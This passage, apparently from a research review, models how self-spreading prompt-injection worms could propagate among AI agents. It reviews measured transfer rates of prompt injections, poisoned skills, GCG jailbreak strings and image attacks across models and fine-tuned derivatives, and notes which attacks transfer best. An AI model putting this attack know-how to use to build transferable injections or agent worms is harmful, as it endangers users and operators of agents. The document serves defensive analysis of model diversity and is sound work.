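As in the model, mixtures in field trials usually reduce disease but seldom eliminate it. Mikaberidze and colleagues cite an analysis of 161 wheat mixtures exposed to stripe rust, a fungal disease. Of these mixtures, 83% had less disease than the average of their varieties grown separately, most often 30% to 50% less. Because the comparison is with the average, it does not show that a mixture has less disease than its most resistant variety would alone.

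### Infections that last

The figure of five contacts assumes that someone cleans an infected agent after one cycle. *AgentWorm* assumes a cleaning rate of 5% per cycle, which raises c to about 100 and lowers the critical value 1/c from 20% to about 1%. Stopping the strain would then take 85 equally used models even with no transfer, and 168 with t = 0.005.

*AgentWorm* converts its rates differently, which gives MiniMax-M2.5 an R0 of 32 rather than the 84 obtained from 100 × 0.84. The two methods give very different results for fast-growing outbreaks but nearly the same result near the threshold, where the paper's formula would put the critical value of t at 1.05%. Under both methods, the strain dies out only if the number of infections that an agent causes in other models per cycle is smaller than the chance of cleaning it in that cycle. Faster cleaning therefore makes diversity more useful.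 If operators cleaned 10% of infected agents per cycle, the critical value would roughly double, to about 2%.

If an infected agent keeps meeting the same five others instead of new ones, then with no transfer five models are enough instead of 85, because the agent soon infects the one neighbour that shares its model and then has nobody left to infect. But the critical value of t rises only from about 1% to about 1.2%, because the agent gets some 20 attempts at each neighbour with an attack that rarely works on another model.

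Shared forums like the one that Wang and Saxena examined are the opposite case, because c grows with the population. In a forum of 1,000 agents, c is 999, so t would have to be below about 0.1% to keep R0 below 1. With no transfer between models and a at 0.84, the agents would have to be split equally among 840 models, or almost one per agent.

### Unequal shares

Users rarely divide themselves evenly among models. The effect is easiest to see when t is zero, so that a strain cannot leave the model it starts in. Each model then has its own separate epidemic, with a reproduction number of c × a × s, where s is the model's share. R0 for the whole population is the largest of these, so the strain cannot spread only if the most popular model has a share below

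1/(ca).

With c = 5 and a = 0.84, this limit is 1/4.2, or 24%. Suppose ten models are in use, and one runs 40% of all agents while the other nine divide the rest. R0 is 1.68, and it would still be 1.68 if ninety more models joined those nine. Adding models lowers R0 only if it reduces the most popular model's share. With 100 contacts per infection instead of 5, the limit on that share is 1.2%.

R0 describes whether a strain can spread, but not how far. In this example, the strain can infect only the 40% of agents that run the popular model. If cleaned agents can be reinfected, infection settles at about 40% of that group, or 16% of the whole population. If every agent ran the popular model, R0 would be 4.2 and infection would settle at 76%. Diversity that is too weak to prevent an outbreak can still make it much smaller if attacks transfer little between models.

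When t is above zero, the epidemics in different models feed each other, and the 24% limit is too generous. Diekmann and colleagues in 1990 gave a test for populations in which individuals mainly infect their own kind. Applied to agents, it splits the infections that an agent causes into two parts. The agent infects ct others spread over all models according to their shares, as if nobody were more vulnerable than anybody else. On top of this, it infects c(a − t)s additional agents of its own model. If this second number is above 1 for any model, the strain can spread within that model alone. If it is below 1, the additional infections form short chains inside the model, with an average of 1/(1 − c(a − t)s) members, counting the first. Every member of such a chain also starts ct new chains across the population. The strain spreads if each chain leads on average to more than one new chain,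 that is, if the sum over all models of

ct × s / (1 − c(a − t)s)

is greater than 1.

Suppose there are eight models and t = 0.10, still with c = 5 and a = 0.84. If all shares are equal, the sum is 0.93 and R0 is 0.96, so the strain dies out. If one model has 20% of the agents and the other seven divide the rest evenly, the sum is 1.08 and R0 is 1.03, so the strain can spread. With no transfer, the strain would die out even when one model had a 20% share.

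### A strain that agents copy word for word

So far, a strain that crosses from model A to model B has become as infectious among B agents as it was among A agents. That could happen if each agent rewrote the strain in words that suit its own model. An infected web page or add-on package, however, contains the same text whichever agent passes it on. The infection probability then depends only on the agent that receives it. Diekmann and colleagues show that in this case R0 is a simple weighted sum,

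R0 = c × (s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + …),

where p₁ is the probability for agents running model 1, and so on.

For a strain that infects one model with probability a and all the others with probability t, equal shares give the same formula as before, and so the same numbers of models. Unequal shares matter more than before. For R0 to stay below 1, the vulnerable model's share has to be below (1 − ct)/(c(a − t)), which is 24% if t is zero, 19% if t is 0.05, 14% if it is 0.10 and 7% if it is 0.15. In the example with eight models, R0 for a strain aimed at the model with a 20% share is 1.24 instead of 1.03. Agents running the less vulnerable models rarely catch the strain, but when they do, they pass on a text that still works well on the vulnerable model.

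For its attack through add-on packages, *AgentWorm* reports success rates of 0.91 for MiniMax-M2.5, 0.89 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.90 for GLM-5, 0.87 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super-120B and 0.53 for Kimi-K2.5. If these rates hold whichever model the sending agent runs, the weighted sum gives an even mix of the five an R0 of 5 × 0.82, or 4.1, counting one cycle's contacts. A population running only MiniMax would have an R0 of 4.55. Splitting the agents among five models from different developers would lower R0 by only a tenth, because the attack depends on how agents treat packages and not on a weakness specific to one model.

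Some strains can also have an R0 above 1 even when the average value of t gives an R0 below 1. In the eight-model example with equal shares, t = 0.10 gave an R0 of 0.96. That value of t could mean that every strain infects agents of other models in 10% of contacts. It could also mean that each strain has a 12% chance of working on each other model, and succeeds at the full rate of 0.84 on the models where it works and never on the rest. In the second case, a strain that works on k of the eight models has an R0 of 4.2 × k/8, which is 0.53 if it works only on its original model and 1.05 if it works on one more. If the chances are independent, 59% of strains work on at least one additional model and so have an R0 above 1, although the average over all strains is 0.96.

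Using more models still helps in that case. With 20 equally used models, a strain would have to work on at least five to pass the threshold, and about 18% of strains would. But the threshold no longer separates safe populations from unsafe ones, because an attacker needs only one strain from the upper end of the range. To estimate the danger, researchers would have to report how many models each attack works on, as well as the average transfer rates between pairs of models. The calculation also assumes that a strain's chances of working stay the same throughout the outbreak. That assumption fails if attackers or agents revise the strain as it spreads.

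### Contacts that are not random

In the matrix, an agent's contacts run each model in proportion to its share of the population. But organisations may well give all their agents the same model and have them work mostly with each other. Suppose that 80% of an agent's contacts are with colleagues running the same model and the rest are random. With c = 5, a = 0.84 and no transfer, R0 is at least 4.2 × 0.8, or about 3.4, however many models the wider population uses. The strain could infect most of an organisation and then spread through the random contacts to other organisations that use the same model.

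Arranging which agents interact can also slow a strain. If every agent dealt only with agents running a different model, R0 would be ct, even with just two models. Under random mixing, R0 approaches ct only as the number of models grows without limit. Research on computer networks has followed this idea for years. *Vulnerability-Aware Resilient Networks* (2020) describes earlier work that assigned software to machines so that those with the same software were kept apart, while the paper itself changes the connections between machines. An operator of AI agents could apply the same principle by choosing a different model for an agent that reads another agent's messages than the one the sender runs.

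Agents also differ in how many others they reach. For sexually transmitted diseases, Diekmann and colleagues show that R0 depends on the mean number of contacts plus the variance divided by the mean, because people with many partners are more likely to catch a disease and more likely to spread it. If 90% of agents have two contacts each and 10% have 32, for example, the mean is 5, but the value that replaces c in the formulas is 21.2, so the critical value of t falls from 20% to under 5%. This holds only if the agents that send the most messages also receive the most. An agent that posts widely but reads little could infect many others, but is less likely to be infected itself.

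Spread can be uneven in simulations. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 53% of the 318 infected agents infected nobody, and the fifth that infected the most others caused 69% of transmissions. An agent's position in the network affected how far the infection travelled from it. We cannot tell from these figures alone whether the agents that spread the strain most were also more exposed to it, so the figures cannot be converted directly into a higher R0.

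Even an accurate R0 can poorly predict an outbreak's final size. *Initial growth rates of malware epidemics fail to predict their reach* (2020) used reports from Microsoft's Defender antivirus, which ran on more than half a billion computers. The vast majority of machines reported no infection during the study. When a few machines are far more susceptible than the rest, malware spreads quickly among them and then slows sharply, so projections from its early growth overestimate how many machines it will reach. A strain that starts among agents running a vulnerable model could behave the same way. Its early growth would reflect the infection probability among agents running that model, while its final reach would depend on how many other models it can infect.

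## Measured transfer between model families

Model diversity can stop a strain only if t, the infection probability between agents running different models, is below 1/c. This threshold is 20% if an infected agent reaches five others before somebody cleans it, and 1% if it reaches a hundred. Most published tests measure how often an attack developed against one model also works on another, which is a simpler quantity than t. The results range from 0% to 100%, depending on the kind of attack and the model it was developed against.

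### Human-written prompt injections

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports the most detailed measurements, from a 2026 competition. Of roughly 272,000 attempts across 41 scenarios, 8,648 succeeded. In each scenario, the attacker controlled one piece of material, such as an email, a code file or a web page, and the agent had a single turn to act on it. The organisers then sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, and reran these 2,679 attacks on all 13 competition models and two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 that does not reason before answering.

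The rerun attacks succeeded 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, the most vulnerable model, and 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 16%, compared with 45% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers also broke the results down by the model on which each attack had first worked:

| Attacks that first worked on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on the other models |
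|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | at least about 50% when repeated | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | more than 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

The overall 2.5% for Opus includes its own 44 attacks. If half of these worked again, they account for 22 of the roughly 67 successes, and attacks from the other twelve models succeeded on Opus at most 1.7% of the time. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by the US government centre that helped with the analysis, also reports that attacks on robust models tend to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round.

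The 44–81% figure comes from a small and unusual sample. With 44 attacks, a measured rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, even if the attacks are independent. They probably are not, because a few skilled participants had a large influence on the results. The largest group of near-identical attacks contained 63, all written by one person, and covered 21 of the 41 scenarios. Participants also broke Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. If those 13 were easy to attack on any model, the high transfer rate is partly due to the scenarios rather than the attacks. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which the organisers warn may inflate transfer.

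Uneven effort by attackers is a less likely explanation for the differences between models, because the organisers hid the models' names and listed them in a different order for each participant. Most models also had a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160.

A larger competition on the same platform a year earlier found a similar pattern. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded. For the transfer tests, the organisers applied a stricter judge and kept up to five attacks per model and scenario, 4,700 in all. Attacks that succeeded on the more robust models again worked on many others. Models from the same developer, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, also tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. One attack, which needed only the harmful request filled in, worked in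 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33% on both Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about these results, Zou says that 15–50% of attacks transfer between models.

Participants in 2025 could attack either by messaging the agent as its user or by planting instructions in material it read. Planted instructions succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct messages 5.7%. A strain that spreads through emails or web pages would use planted instructions, the more successful route.

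### Why transfer is lopsided

In the competitions, participants chose what to try on which model, so the attacks on different models were not comparable. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same 630 attacks on six models. Each attack combined one of 18 everyday tasks, on copies of six popular websites including Gmail and LinkedIn, with one of 35 texts written to persuade the agent to click a button or link. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked. The table shows what percentage of the attacks that succeeded on one model also succeeded on another.

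| Attacks that worked on | Success rate on that model | GPT-5 | Claude | Gemini | GPT-OSS | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13 | – | 90.0 | 78.8 | 81.2 | 88.8 | 73.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20 | 56.2 | – | 71.9 | 69.5 | 83.6 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 32.8 | 47.9 | – | 59.9 | 76.0 | 39.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27 | 38.0 | 52.0 | 67.3 | – | 76.0 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43 | 26.0 | 39.2 | 53.5 | 47.6 | – | 29.3 |
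| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 | 56.7 | 77.9 | 72.1 | 68.3 | 76.9 | – |

Attacks that worked on GPT-5 transferred at an average rate of 82.5%, compared with 39.1% for attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1. Korgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker should develop attacks against the most robust model.

The transfer rates in the two directions differ largely because more attacks worked on one model than on the other. Of the 630 attacks, 80 worked on GPT-5, 273 on DeepSeek-R1, and 71 on both. Those 71 are 89% of GPT-5's total but only 26% of DeepSeek's. Whenever researchers try the same attacks on two models, the transfer rate is higher from the model with fewer successful attacks, because the overlap is divided by a smaller number.

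If success on one model were independent of success on the other, transfer rates would match the overall success rates: 43% of the attacks that worked on GPT-5 would also work on DeepSeek, and 13% of those that worked on DeepSeek would also work on GPT-5. Both measured transfer rates are about twice as high, so the models share weaknesses. Some of these have little to do with the wording. Of the 80 successful attacks on GPT-5, 77 used a button instead of a link, and buttons worked better on every model. If half of all the attacks used buttons, this alone would raise the expected GPT-5-to-DeepSeek transfer rate from 43% to about 59%. The position of the text on the page also matters. In a separate test on the LinkedIn copy with three open models, moving the text from a random post to the profile's "About" section raised success from 4% to 52%.

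A low attack success rate can also reflect the agent's incompetence. Only 17% of attacks on Llama 4 Maverick succeeded, but the model also completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks. An agent that fails to navigate a website may never get far enough to make the click an attack requires.

A test with jailbreaks shows that lopsided transfer can have causes other than arithmetic. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) used a program to search for jailbreaks that place a harmful request at the end of an invented conversation. With up to 100 attempts per request, the program found working jailbreaks for all 50 harmful requests on three open models and for 45 on a fourth, gpt-oss-120b. The researchers then replayed selected jailbreaks from each model on the other three. The table gives the percentage of replayed jailbreaks that worked, with the models ordered from least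 to most robust by their average resistance to five attack methods.

| Jailbreaks found on | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 70B | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | – | 64 | 16 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92 | – | 8 | 6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82 | 70 | – | 24 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 70 | 46 | 72 | – |

On average, 72% of the jailbreaks worked when moved to a less robust model and 20% when moved to a more robust one. The program eventually found jailbreaks for nearly every request on every model, so the difference cannot come from unequal totals as it does in TRAP. It more likely arises because a search against a weak model can stop at a crude attack, while a search against a robust model has to continue until it finds a better one. Within ten attempts, the program succeeded for every request on Qwen3-8B but for only 40% of requests on gpt-oss-120b, where it needed up to 100 attempts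 to reach 90%.

Robust models also need a different kind of attack. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) had one language model write prompt injections against another and improve them step by step. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, simply claiming to give orders from an administrator often worked on the first attempt. Such claims mostly failed against GPT-5. The injections that worked on it presented the attacker's goal as part of the user's task.

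Attacks do not always work best on the model used to prepare them. *NameTrap* (2026) tests whether misleading variable names can lead coding agents to write insecure code. It prepared names with one model and tried them on others, using ten models and three agent programs. In 68 of 261 combinations, or 26%, the names worked better on the new model than on the one used to prepare them. One set prepared with GPT-5.4-mini worked 10% of the time on that model and 85% of the time on a DeepSeek model.

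Defenders can also use lopsided transfer. If jailbreaks for large models usually work on small ones, a small model can test whether a prompt is dangerous using little compute. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* describes a filter that has small models answer a prompt before the large model receives it, then checks their answers for harmful content. This filter reduced the share of missed jailbreaks by 32% on average compared with one that reads only the prompt, although the benefit varied widely between tests.

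### Jailbreaks replayed on commercial models

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also took the 40 most harmful jailbreaks found on gpt-oss-120b and replayed them unchanged on five commercial models. The jailbreaks worked 90% of the time on GPT-4o mini and 70% on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The difference between the two Claude models is a single jailbreak, but the gap between them and the other three is much too large to be chance. This gap suggests that a developer's safety training matters more than the size of the model.

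gpt-oss-120b was both the source of the jailbreaks and the judge of the answers, so any bias in its judgement affects all five results. The format of the jailbreaks matters more for contagion, because an infected agent can usually send only a message or a file. The researchers instead sent each invented conversation as if the model had taken part in it, with separate turns for the user and the assistant. When they put the same content into one long message, the average success rate on the four open models fell from 97.5% to 73.5%. Counting only answers with the highest harm score, it fell from 90% to 29%. The replays on commercial models used the full conversation format, so they probably overestimate what a message could achieve.

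### Optimised strings and readable text

An attacker with a copy of a model can also use a program to search for characters that make the model misbehave. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), repeatedly replaces small pieces of text, called tokens, and keeps the replacements that make the desired answer more likely. The result usually looks like random fragments of words and code. Hofer and colleagues used GCG to surround an attacker's instruction with 30 tokens optimised on Qwen3-4B, then tried the strings on seven larger or commercial models.

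The researchers chose 20 combinations of user task and attacker's goal in which the strings had worked at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B. On that model, strings optimised for a single combination succeeded 61% of the time, and strings optimised for many tasks at once succeeded 48% of the time. On Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, the rates were 25% and 36%. On two versions of the still larger Qwen3-235B, they were between 22% and 30%. Outside the family, both kinds of string succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the strings for many tasks succeeded 7.7% of the time.

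Optimised strings used to transfer better. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* cites success rates of over 85% on GPT-3.5 and over 45% on GPT-4 and Claude 1 for the original GCG jailbreaks of 2023, which came from much smaller open models. That test asked only for a harmful answer, whereas an agent has to carry out a specific action with the right details. Developers have also had three years to train their models against such attacks. The published figures do not show how much each of these differences contributed to the decline in transfer.

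Readable attacks transferred much better between families in both competitions and in TRAP. One likely reason is that different models learn from largely similar text and respond to ordinary sentences in similar ways, so a persuasive request has roughly the same meaning to all of them. Training doesn't teach them a common response to a string of fragments, so a string that works exploits a peculiarity of the model it was optimised on, which another model may lack. Hofer and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Strings optimised for many tasks did worse on Qwen3-4B than those optimised for a single task, but better on every other Qwen model, as one would expect if the wider search had found weaknesses less specific to one model.

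The comparison is not entirely fair to optimised strings, because Hofer and colleagues replayed only these on the other models. They developed their readable injections separately for each model, reaching about 45% on Qwen3-4B and 5% on GPT-5. Optimised attacks can also transfer between families. *SEAL* (2026) attacks agents through the descriptions of their tools, which it optimises on either a Qwen or a Llama model. Texts based on a structural pattern still worked on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5. Texts based on a contradiction transferred less well, perhaps because models handle inconsistencies differently.

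Readability also affects whether an attack survives copying. A string of fragments has to arrive intact, so it could spread through files and web pages but hardly through messages that agents write in their own words. In the AgentWorm tests, readable instructions also became less effective when agents rewrote them, but most copies still worked.

### Images

Adversarial images used against vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are the clearest case of an attack that often fails to transfer. In 2024, two groups found that images that jailbroke one of these models failed on others. Yet researchers have known for more than a decade that an image altered to fool one image classifier often fools others. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the difference in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*.

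Their explanation distinguishes a model's input from its internal representation, the list of numbers into which it converts the input. Suppose a model converts an input x into a representation φ(x) and computes its output as w·φ(x), where w is a fixed list of weights. A second model can produce the same outputs with a different representation, Q⁻¹φ(x), and different weights, Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. If an attacker changes the input x, the two models' outputs still match, so the attack transfers perfectly. If the attacker instead adds a change δ directly to the representation, the output shifts by w·δ in the first model and by w·Qδ in the second, and these shifts are equal only if the two representations happen to be aligned.

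If Q is a random rotation, the effect on the second model, as a fraction of the effect on the first, averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√H, where H is the number of dimensions in the representation. With 4,096 dimensions, the effect on the second model is typically under 2% of the effect on the first, and it is as likely to be in the wrong direction as in the right one.

Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts on a vision-language model much like a change to the model's internal representations. In many of these models, a separate vision component converts the image into numbers and passes them to a language model. The language model learned from text, so text attacks should transfer and image attacks should not. To test this, they optimised text strings on two vision-language models at a time and tried them on 14 others. Success rates on the new models ranged from 0% to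 100% and tended to be higher when the new model contained the same language model as a source model. Sharing a vision component made little difference. They could also make image jailbreaks transfer, but only between models whose representations were very similar.

These 16 models were research systems that shared components, and the strings only had to produce a harmful answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence about related models than about different commercial ones, and its very high rates need not conflict with the failure of optimised strings on GPT-5 and Claude.

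In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) produced image attacks that transferred between models more successfully than those from earlier methods. They attribute the earlier failures to overfitting, meaning that the search picked up details of a single model. Their method constrained the image pattern, transformed it during the search, and rewarded answers with the right meaning instead of exact words. The lack of transfer in 2024 was therefore partly a limitation of the attacks, and a defence that relies on poor transfer may not last.

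### Models released in 2026

Attacks through add-on packages have the highest transfer rates measured on recent models. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tests poisoned "skills", which are packages of instructions that an agent loads when it needs them for a task. Its attack uses two skills, one of which prepares files that lead the agent to follow the other. After refinement on one model, the attack succeeded on others 79% to 97% of the time. Versions refined on GLM-5.3-Flash reached 95% on MiniMax-M3 and 96% on GPT-5.5. A simpler version without the prepared files never succeeded, because the agents never read the skill containing the harmful instructions.

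The most robust models have become much harder to attack with existing prompt injections. Gray Swan, which ran both competitions, has developed a new benchmark with Anthropic and government institutes. It replaced the one from the 2025 competition, on which Claude models had nearly perfect scores. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, describes the new benchmark as a fixed set of 1,130 widely effective attacks in 28 scenarios. A single attempt succeeded 0.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Claude Opus 5. Within 15 attempts, the rates were 5.5% and 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, reports the best result of any Claude model up to that point.

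These results extend the earlier finding for Opus 4.5 that attacks from other models rarely work on the most robust models. They do not show how well a model would resist attacks written for it. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained a language model to write prompt injections and found that this attacker also succeeded against GPT-6-Luna, which was not used in its training.

### The rates beside the critical value

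Like most jailbreak tests, these tests measured whether an agent adopts an attack but not whether the attack persists or is copied onward, so none of them measured infection. In TRAP, Korgul and colleagues counted an attack as successful as soon as the agent clicked and did not follow what happened next. The 2026 competition stopped after the agent's single turn. If an attack succeeds against another model's agents at rate r, the infection probability t is r multiplied by the chance that an agent which adopts the attack also passes on a working copy. For t to reach the critical value 1/c, that chance must be at least 1/(cr).

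| Attack and direction | Success rate on the new model | Chance of onward copying needed, c = 5 | Chance of onward copying needed, c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned skills, between recent models | 79–97% | 21–25% | 1.0–1.3% |
| TRAP, from GPT-5 (average) | 82.5% | 24% | 1.2% |
| TRAP, from DeepSeek-R1 (average) | 39.1% | 51% | 2.6% |
| 2026 competition, from Opus 4.5 | 44–81% | 25–45% | 1.2–2.3% |
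| 2026 competition, to Opus 4.5 | at most 1.7% | impossible | at least 59% |
| Optimised strings, Qwen3-4B to Gemini 2.5 Flash | at most 7.7% | impossible | at least 13% |
| Optimised strings, Qwen3-4B to GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | impossible | over 50% |

Between 85% and 99% of the agents that saved the AgentWorm attack passed it on, depending on the model, which suggests how high the chance of onward copying can be for an attack designed to spread. If a readable prompt injection copied itself even half as reliably, t would exceed 20% for most of the transfer rates in the table. Optimised strings and attacks on Opus 4.5 would stay below 20%, but some of them could still exceed the critical value of 1% that applies with a hundred contacts per infection.

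These success rates probably overstate how well a circulating strain would do. Competition participants could read the agent's whole conversation before writing an attack, and the organisers reran each attack in the scenario it was written for, whereas a strain would have to work on agents with unknown tasks. In TRAP, rewording up to a fifth of an attack to mention the user's task raised average success from 3% to 19% on one task and from 7% to 17% on another. Hofer and colleagues found that their readable injections, optimised for many tasks, still worked well on Qwen3-4B when applied to travel bookings, a kind of task absent from the optimisation, but their success rate on GPT-5 fell to zero.

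The competition's rule that most attacks also had to stay hidden from the user has the opposite effect, lowering the official attack success rate, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only 24% of the harmful actions by Opus 4.5 met the additional requirements, so it carried out the planted instruction in about 2% of attempts, four times its official rate.

The critical value 1/c also assumes that attacks transfer equally well in both directions. For two equally common models, R0 depends on the product of the two rates, so transfer of 60% one way and 1% the other has the same effect as about 8% both ways. This calculation is reasonable if agents rewrite the strain for their own model, but misleading if they copy the text word for word, because a text that has already worked on the robust model does not lose strength as it spreads.

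Suppose that half of agents run Opus 4.5, the rest run a weaker model, c is 5, and every agent that adopts a strain passes it on. A strain that works half the time on the weaker model and never on Opus has an R0 of 1.25. A strain that works 50% of the time on Opus and 60% on the weaker model has an R0 of 2.75. Participants in the competition needed about 200 attempts for each success against Opus and about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Robust models therefore make widely infectious strains harder to find, but do little to slow the spread of such a strain once someone has it.

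## Weaknesses passed on through shared base models and distillation

Strings that Hofer and colleagues optimised on the small model Qwen3-4B almost never worked on GPT-5 or Claude, but they worked in 22–36% of attempts on larger Qwen models. Many products with unrelated names run on models derived from the same base model, and a strain might spread between them as easily as between two Qwen models.

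### How one model becomes many products

Few companies can afford to train a large language model from scratch. The developer first trains the model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Some developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and other companies build on them. These companies usually fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples from their own field, such as customer service or programming. They may also compress it to run on cheaper hardware, and they sell it under their own name.

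Models derived from the same base model form a lineage, even if different companies sell them. A model family is the set of models that one developer releases under one name, and it can include several base models. For example, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B belong to one family, but Meta trained each from scratch. Distillation adds another line of descent, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). A student can therefore be built on one company's base model and get much of its later training from another company's teacher.

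Fine-tuning is brief compared with the original training. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 8,000 to 80,000 examples each, which took about 45 minutes on eight processors for the smaller models. LoRA, a popular method, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small set of added ones. A fine-tuned model therefore keeps most of what the base model learned about language and most of its internal representations.

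Refusals survive fine-tuning less reliably. The models that Tan and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless examples still refused nearly all plainly harmful requests. But Angell (2026), in a talk on jailbreak transfer, reported that models trained on another model's harmless answers stopped refusing unless the training data also contained refusals. The amount and kind of training may explain the difference. A company that fine-tunes carelessly can therefore add new weaknesses to those its product has inherited.

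### Jailbreaks built on the base model

Tan and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks built on a base model also work on models fine-tuned from it. They started with eight open, safety-trained models, seven with 7 or 8 billion weights and one with 13 billion. They fine-tuned each on five datasets: two general, two for programming and one for mathematics. The attacker has a copy of the base model but cannot query or inspect the fine-tuned models.

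The researchers optimised strings for 100 harmful requests with GCG, the search method that Hofer and colleagues also used. A jailbreak counted only if it worked on both the model it was built on and the fine-tuned target. The table gives the percentage that worked on both, averaged over the five fine-tuned versions of each base. For the last column, the researchers built the strings on Llama-2-7B together with Vicuna, which is itself a fine-tuned Llama 2.

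| Base of the target | Built on the target itself | Built on the target's base | Built on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.4 | 24.4 | 40.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 29.6 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.8 | 12.4 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 43.8 | 17.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen-7B | 48.4 | 17.8 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.0 | 30.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 65.0 | 24.4 | 9.8 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 70.2 | 39.6 | 21.8 |

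Attack strings built on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna worked 40.2% of the time on models derived from Llama-2-7B and 0.6–21.8% of the time on models derived from other bases. Some of this gap could reflect how easy each target is to break, but comparing the last two columns row by row avoids that problem. For the seven other bases, strings built on the target's own base succeeded 21.5% of the time on average, compared with 9.2% for strings built on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna. Strings from the target's own base did better in every case except DeepSeek.

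The strings that broke models derived from Llama-2-7B in 40.2% of cases hardly ever broke models derived from Llama-2-13B, even though the two base models have the same developer, name and release date. For this kind of attack, transfer depended on sharing a base model rather than a family name.

The purpose a company fine-tuned its model for made little difference. Attack strings built using only Llama-2-7B worked on 21–27% of requests, whether the product was a general assistant, a programming assistant or a math problem solver.

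The table gives shares of all strings, including those that failed on the base, so its figures are lower than transfer rates. Dividing the third column by the second gives a rough transfer rate of 32% to 56%, depending on the base. This assumes that GCG breaks a base about as often as it breaks that base's products when aimed at them directly.

These rates are high enough to affect whether R0 exceeds 1. Suppose ten products each have 10% of all agents, with c = 5 and a = 0.84 as in earlier examples. If a strain can't leave the product it starts in, R0 is 0.42. If four of the products share a base and a strain infects all four equally well, R0 is 1.68, the same as for a single product with 40% of all agents. The strain can spread once the infection probability between two products with that base exceeds about 0.39, which is 46% of the probability within one product. Some of the rough transfer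 rates for GCG strings are above that value and some are below it.

A stronger attack from the same paper transferred more often, but its success depended less on whether the models shared a base. Tan and colleagues found that they could predict from a base model's internal representations whether a jailbreak would survive fine-tuning. For Llama-2-7B, the predictions were right at least about 75% of the time, even for a model fine-tuned on mathematics when they had been derived only from models fine-tuned on other subjects. Much of what determines whether a jailbreak survives is therefore already present in the base model. The researchers used these predictions to guide a search for jailbreaks, which then worked on 63–89% of requests to models fine-tuned from the same base. Success usually fell on models with a different base, but often stayed above 60%. Jailbreaks built on Qwen-7B worked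 better on models fine-tuned from DeepSeek than on those fine-tuned from Qwen-7B.

Filters that look for unnatural text did not stop any of these jailbreaks, so the pattern resembles transfer between model families, where readable attacks transferred more widely than GCG strings. A shared base matters most for attacks that would otherwise work on only one model. Chang and colleagues' results fit this too, since sharing a pretrained model made only a small difference to the average success of ordinary jailbreak prompts.

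The evidence comes from models old and small by current standards. Tan and colleagues also tested two Llama models with 70 billion weights, and the stronger attack still succeeded 52–64% of the time. But they fine-tuned these two only with LoRA, so the result may not hold for products whose makers retrain all the weights.

### Measuring how similar two models are

Models built from the same base are an extreme case of similar models. Angell and colleagues asked whether similarity predicts transfer more generally, using the 20 models and 10,329 jailbreak prompts mentioned earlier. The prompts apply 33 jailbreak strategies to each of 313 harmful requests. The models come from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and have between half a billion and 70 billion weights.

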